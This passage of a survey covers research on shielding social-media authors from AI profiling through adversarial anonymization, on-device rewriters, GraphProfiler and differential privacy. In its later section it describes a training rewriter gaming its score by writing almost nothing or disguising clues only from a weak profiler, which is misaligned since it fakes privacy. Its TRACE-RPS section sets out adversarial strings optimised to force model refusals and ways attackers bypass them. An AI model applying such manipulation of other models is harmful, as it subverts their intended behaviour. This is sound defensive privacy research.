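| Original | Nights on the ward again. Slept through two alarms, then the one o'clock gun nearly killed me. Twelve years in this job and I still jump. | Lives in Edinburgh, where the castle fires a gun at one o'clock. Nurse or doctor ("the ward"). At least in their thirties ("twelve years"). |
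| After round 1 | Night shift again. Slept through two alarms, then the lunchtime gun nearly killed me. Years in this job and I still jump. | Lives in Edinburgh or Cape Town, which both fire a gun around midday. Works nights. No confident guess about age. |
| After round 2 | Night shift again. Slept through two alarms, then a loud bang outside nearly killed me. Years in this job and I still jump. | Works nights. No confident guess about city or age. |

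The first rewrite made the mention of the gun vaguer, but the second round of profiling showed that it hadn't hidden the city. The joke is also weaker, because readers can't tell that the author hears the bang every day, and so the last sentence no longer quite makes sense.

### How well it worked

Staab and colleagues tested adversarial anonymization on 426 real Reddit profiles. From the original comments, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes that human readers had labelled. A commercial anonymization tool from Microsoft reduced this to 66.3%. Adversarial anonymization, with GPT-4 as both profiler and rewriter, reduced it to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment.

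GPT-4 was also the attacker in the final test, so the defence had in effect already been tried against that model. Staab and colleagues say their checks with other attackers support the results.

The profiler's explanations made a large difference. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without them, five rounds gave worse privacy and utility than two rounds with them.

The overall figures don't show the difference between countries and cities, which is important because a city narrows the search for a person far more than a country does. After three rounds, the attacker still correctly identified 46% of the countries it had to infer, but only 1.3% of the cities. With Microsoft's tool, it correctly identified 59% of the countries and 25% of the cities.

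Some of the attacker's remaining correct guesses come from the subject of the text rather than any particular clue in it. In one case, the rewriter removed every mention of the author's sex from a text about shades of lipstick, but the attacker still guessed that the author was a woman, because most people who write about lipstick are women. The rewriter could have prevented this only by changing the subject.

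In a separate study, 50 people rated 200 rewritten synthetic texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, texts from adversarial anonymization scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Microsoft's tool. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

### Versions that run on the user's own device

If a small language model on a phone or laptop does the rewriting, the original text never has to leave the device. But small models are worse than large ones at both finding clues about the author and removing them. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 tended to mistake harmless details for clues and rewrite them until little of the original story was left.

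The solution is a third role, the arbitrator, which checks each supposed clue against the text and rejects the doubtful ones. If none remain, the rewriting stops. The same small model can play all three roles, because checking a given inference is easier than making a good one. On synthetic Reddit conversations, the arbitrator raised the score for preserving meaning from 3.5 to 7.1 out of 10. The attacker's accuracy was 21.3% with the arbitrator and 19.5% without it, compared with 44.4% on the original texts.

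Another approach is to train a small model for the task. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, had GPT-4o carry out adversarial anonymization on comments from SynthPAI, the benchmark of invented people. They used the results to teach an 8-billion-parameter model, SEAL, to profile authors, rewrite their comments and judge its own rewrites. Three rounds with SEAL reduced GPT-4's accuracy at profiling the authors from 62.5% to 26.3%. Models with about 1 billion parameters, which would run more easily on a phone, were less effective.

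SEAL learns by imitating GPT-4o, which limits how much it can improve. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, added a stage of trial and error. Their model writes eight versions of each training comment, and a frozen copy of the model scores them:

score = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × utility.

Training then makes the model more likely to produce the versions that scored above the group's average. A version fails outright if its utility is below 0.55, or if it is less than half or more than twice the length of the original. Without the length limit, the model learned to avoid revealing anything by writing almost nothing.

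Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared the methods using GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as the attacker and as the judge of whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning. The harder texts reveal personal information only through context rather than obvious keywords.

| Method | Attributes inferred | Meaning kept (0–1) | Attributes inferred, harder texts | Meaning kept, harder texts |
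|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Adversarial anonymization with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 | 45.4% | 0.68 |
| SEAL, best balance | 26.2% | 0.60 | 42.0% | 0.57 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 | 37.9% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 | 33.2% | 0.36 |

The small models hide more than the larger one, but they also change the meaning more. This is unsurprising for GRASP, whose score gives privacy nine times as much weight as utility. Some attributes can still be inferred after rewriting. GLM-5 inferred 54% of the incomes from the most private version of the ordinary texts, compared with 56% from the originals. A full round takes about 14 seconds on the device, so five rounds take over a minute per comment.

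These tests of SEAL and GRASP treated each comment separately, so they do not show how much a profiler could infer from all of a user's rewritten posts together.

### Finding the posts that matter

Few people would want to rewrite their entire history, but the profiler in *GraphProfiler* could show them which posts to start with, because it traces each inference to the posts behind it. A language model reads every post separately and extracts facts such as "works part-time" or "worries about rent". Software links these facts in a network and records which post each one came from. To infer an attribute, the model receives the relevant part of the network and must cite the facts it uses, and the software looks up the posts they came from.

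This makes the profiler only slightly less accurate. Its 86.7% success rate on SynthPAI compares with 88.3% for AutoProfiler when both used GPT-4o.

Another test used 93,591 comments from 208 real Reddit users, after filtering out comments that directly stated the author's age or sex. The profiler was right about age in 80.8% of cases and about sex in 88.5%. It cited a median of only 2.6% of a user's posts for age and 3.1% for sex, or about a dozen comments for a user with the average of 450.

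To find out whether the cited posts mattered, the researchers took 30 users from each dataset whose attributes the profiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and ran the profiler again. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random posts instead.

| Data | Still inferred without the cited posts | Still inferred without random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Real Reddit users (age and sex) | 73.3% | 88.3% |
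| SynthPAI (eight attributes) | 66.4% | 80.9% |

Most of the inferences were still correct without the cited posts, and the fall from 100% to 73.3% overstates the effect of removing them. The test included only inferences that had been right the first time, so random variation between runs could only lower the score. The difference of about 15 percentage points between the columns is a better estimate, though a rough one because each dataset had only 30 users.

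A long post history can contain several clues to the same attribute. If an author deletes a post about revising for school exams, another about a first driving lesson may still reveal their age. The author would therefore need to run the profiler again after each set of changes and delete or rewrite the posts it cites next. The study did not test how many rounds this would take, or whether rewriting the cited posts works as well as deleting them. Even with no clues left, a random guess at the author's sex would be right about half the time.

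### Making the model decline to answer

An attacker can still ask a model to guess an author's personal attributes, no matter how much the posts have been rewritten. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with TRACE-RPS, which combines two defences.

TRACE is a more precise form of adversarial anonymization. It gives the rewriter the profiler's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the words that seem to have influenced the inference most. The list comes from a language model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word when producing the next.

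RPS adds a short string of text to the post that makes a model refuse to profile the author. A program starts with a handwritten string, replaces a few pieces of it at random and keeps the change if a refusal becomes more likely. It does this up to 10,000 times. For a string *s*, it tries to maximise

*J*(*s*) = log P("I") + 5 × log P("cannot" or "apologize" | "I"),

where the probabilities are those of the first two words of the model's answer. The search is fairly cheap, because the model only has to produce one or two words per attempt.

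The table shows the results on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as the rewriter.

| Attacker | No defence | Rewriting only | Rewriting and added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | not tested |

In the figures close to zero, every refusal counts as a failure for the attacker. An attacker who guessed at random whenever the model refused would get about 14% of the answers right.

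The search needs the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, which users of closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini cannot get. Yan and colleagues therefore used it only on open models, which anyone can download. Against closed models they used rewriting alone, which left 24% to 42% of attributes inferable, depending on the model, the rewriter and the dataset.

Some open models answer even after starting with a refusal. For one such model, Qwen2.5, the researchers searched for added text that leads to a wrong answer instead, such as "male" for a woman. Without any rewriting, the added text reduced the model's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%. However, the program needs the true value to choose a false one. For an attribute with two values, an attacker who recognised the trick could reverse the answer, as with BlurMe.

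An attacker can also remove the added text. Yan and colleagues tested this on posts that had added text but no rewriting. When GPT-4o first removed anything that looked out of place, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 23.6% for Llama 2 and from 0% to 33.9% for Llama 3.1. Both figures are still well below the accuracy without a defence, perhaps because the filter missed some additions or removed parts of the real post. The added string would offer no protection against a person who copied only the readable part of a post, but the rewriting would still work.

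There are probably other ways around the refusal. The search can stop once the model gives "I" a probability of 80% and a refusal word after it a probability of 55%. This is enough if the model always picks the most likely word, as it did in the tests. If it chose words at random according to their probabilities, it would start with such a refusal only about 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.55), and the attacker could keep asking. Anyone running a downloaded model can also write the first words of its answer.

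Yan and colleagues did not test whether the added text still works after a model update. The closest evidence comes from a string that they optimised on three Llama models and then tried on two from the newer Llama 3.2 series, where accuracy fell from 33.1% to 6.9% for one and from 54.1% to 0% for the other. This is encouraging, but the models are closely related. A post can stay online for a decade, and its author would have to keep replacing the string as new models appeared.

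### Keeping what the post is for

Most rewriting methods are designed to hide every attribute, even one that the post is about. Suppose a new father asks a parenting forum how to get his baby to sleep, and mentions that he works at the port and lives next to the stadium. Other parents need to know that he has a baby, but not where he works or lives.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, built IntentAnony, which uses a post's purpose to decide how much to hide. A language model identifies the purpose, such as asking for information or expressing feelings, and lists the clues to each of the author's personal attributes. The system then gives each attribute one of five levels of protection, from almost no change to complete removal, depending on the purpose and the setting. The rewriter keeps or generalizes the clues needed for that purpose and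 weakens or removes the others.

On one set of Reddit-style conversations, IntentAnony reduced the attacker's accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%. Ordinary adversarial anonymization reduced it about as far, to 36.5%, but its utility score was 0.79 out of 1, compared with 0.92 for IntentAnony. On SynthPAI, IntentAnony again had much higher utility, but the attacker inferred 41.0% of the attributes, compared with 33.4% after ordinary adversarial anonymization. The utility score partly measures how many of the original words remain, so it favours any method that changes less.

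The method depends on correctly recognising a post's purpose. Agreement between four language models and human labels was between 0.70 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the sensitive attribute is the purpose of the post, as when somebody asks for advice about an illness, the rewritten post will still reveal it.

### Rewriting with differential privacy

None of these methods offers a guarantee, because a better profiler might always find a clue that the rewriter missed. Local differential privacy offers one if a program applies it to whole posts, so that any two posts are similarly likely to produce a given rewritten text.

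That guarantee conflicts directly with keeping the meaning. Suppose an author might be posting any one of 1,000 different messages, and the program preserves each of them with the same probability *p*. Each message must then also turn into each of the other 999 with a probability of at least *p*e^(−ε). Since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1,

*p* ≤ 1 / (1 + 999e^(−ε)).

With ε = 1, a fairly strict setting, rewriting preserves the right message less than 0.3% of the time. To preserve it 90% of the time, ε must be at least 9.1. At that setting, a rewritten text can be about 9,000 times as likely to come from one message as from another, so the privacy guarantee is very weak.

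Duan and colleagues tested one such method, DP-BART, for comparison. It converts a text into numbers, adds random noise and generates a new text from the result. The attacker's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 26.5%, but the score for preserving meaning was only 2.7 out of 10, and 98% of the rewritten texts contained invented information. The method with the arbitrator hid more and kept far more of the meaning, but it offers no guarantee.

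ε alone does not show how well a rewritten text hides its source in practice. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which an attacker has a rewritten text and several candidate originals and picks the closest one. The attacker can compare the wording or the embeddings, and the embeddings may still match when few of the original words are left.

### Posts already copied

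Rewriting works best before a post goes online, because editing a comment on Reddit does not change the copies in public archives.

Rewriting an old post could help an attacker who has the original, because the differences between the two versions show what the author wanted to hide. The benefit of rewriting new posts depends on the attribute. Old posts about a job or a home city eventually go out of date, so rewriting new ones could protect the author's next job or city. It cannot hide a place of birth that an archived comment already reveals, because that information never goes out of date.

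### Stronger profilers

Every result in this section depends on which model the attacker uses. When Yan and colleagues gave the same rewritten SynthPAI comments to different models, the smallest Llama 2 inferred 24.6% of the attributes and Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred 34.7%. More capable models have appeared since, and they can analyse any rewritten post that is still online.

A rewriter trained against a weak profiler may learn to disguise clues instead of removing them. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw this when they changed their scoring to count only the profiler's correct guesses against a rewrite. The rewriter learned to reword clues just enough to mislead the small model it trained against, but GLM-5, a stronger model, could still interpret them. On the harder texts, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of the attributes after this training, compared with 37.7% when every confident guess counted, right or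 wrong.

The attackers in these tests had only the posts, but an agent like the one Paleka and colleagues built could combine a rewritten post with public registers or a relative's photographs. Staab and colleagues also excluded methods that rely purely on writing style from their comparison, so their results do not show whether rewriting would prevent deanonymization by style.

### Losing the author's voice

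A rewritten post can be readable but no longer sound like a particular person. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, a James Bond fan remembers imagining himself, "a bloke in Montreal", in Sean Connery's roles. The rewritten version calls him "a person in a city" and replaces Bond and Connery with "famous movies". The attacker now guesses that the author is a woman, so the defence has worked, but other Bond fans would have little reason to reply.

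Rewriting can strip the character from even a one-line post. Kim and colleagues tried to rewrite "Debugging life like it's faulty code!" to hide that its author was a software developer. Microsoft's tool left the sentence unchanged, and a paraphrasing program only replaced "code" with "program". SEAL produced "Figuring things out like they're puzzles to be solved!", which hides the occupation but also removes the joke.

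Inventing false details can keep a post livelier than making everything vague. IncogniText, another method that Duan and colleagues tested, adds misleading clues. For example, it might turn the bloke in Montreal into a bloke in Leeds. The attacker inferred only 12.3% of the attributes correctly, but about 65% of the texts contained invented information, which raises the same question of honesty as decoy posts.

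### Trusting the rewriting tool

If the rewriting model runs in the cloud, the company that operates it receives the original post, including everything the author wanted to hide. Duan and colleagues call this a privacy paradox. A rewriting service could collect posts that people considered too revealing to publish. For many users, this could be worse than the risk that a stranger profiles them.

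A model on the user's own device avoids this problem, as long as the software keeps the text there. But SEAL and GRASP have to be good at profiling to rewrite well, so anyone who downloads such a model could also use it to profile other people. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge this risk but note that more capable profilers are already publicly available.

The user also has to trust the tool to determine when a post is safe. Staab and colleagues suggest showing users the profiler's guesses after each round so that they can decide whether to continue. This would help users notice when a rewrite has changed their meaning. It could also give them false confidence, because a larger profiler may detect clues that a small one misses.
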